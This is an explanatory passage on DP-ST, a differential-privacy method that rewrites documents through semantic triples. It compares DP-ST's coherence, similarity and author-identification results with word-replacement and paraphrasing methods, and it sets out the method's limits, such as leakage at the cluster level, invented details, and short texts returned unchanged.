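Some of the same researchers tried protecting fewer, larger pieces of text. Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025), in *Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees*, reduce a document to *semantic triples*, each consisting of a subject, a verb and an object, such as "patient, stopped, lithium". Their system, DP-ST, uses 13.4 million public triples from web pages, sorted into 50,000 to 200,000 clusters. It replaces each private triple with a public one picked at random from the closest cluster,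 favouring those most like the original. A small language model then turns the chosen triples into prose.

The researchers gave every method the same privacy budget per document. The table shows their results for Yelp reviews, which average 209 words. TEM replaces single words, and DP-Prompt has a model paraphrase the text with random word choices. Coherence is a language model's rating out of 1, and the last column shows results for a classifier trained on treated text.

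| Method | ε per review | Coherence | Similarity to the original | Authors identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | – | 0.62 | – | 95% |
| TEM | 21 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 70% |
| DP-Prompt | 21 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 23% |
| DP-ST | 21 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 28% |
| TEM | 208 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 65% |
| DP-Prompt | 208 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 35% |
| DP-ST | 208 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 31% |

DP-ST was clearly better than word replacement at both privacy budgets, but it beat paraphrasing only at the smaller one. By the paper's own measure, averaged over five collections, DP-ST was the only method whose privacy gains outweighed its losses in quality.

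Its scores hardly change when the privacy budget grows tenfold, which suggests that the noise isn't the main reason for them. Meisenbacher and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only within a cluster, so it doesn't hide which cluster a triple belongs to. With 200,000 clusters, knowing the cluster can reveal up to 17.6 bits of information, about three times what is needed to identify one of 47 diseases. If "patient, stopped, lithium" landed in a cluster about psychiatric drugs, every possible replacement would reveal that topic. Larger clusters would hide more, but the replacements would be less accurate.

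The rewritten documents also lose much of their detail. In one review, a customer praised a photo-album service for its price, delivery and quality, and mentioned owning six of its books. DP-ST extracted three triples, and the rewritten review describes a great experience for a "young person" and a picture gallery. It omits all the practical information and invents the young person. An invented detail like that could be dangerous in a medical note.

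The DP-ST software also returns a text unchanged if it finds no triples in it, a problem a hospital would have to fix before using DP-ST. Meisenbacher and colleagues warn that this could expose short texts in particular.
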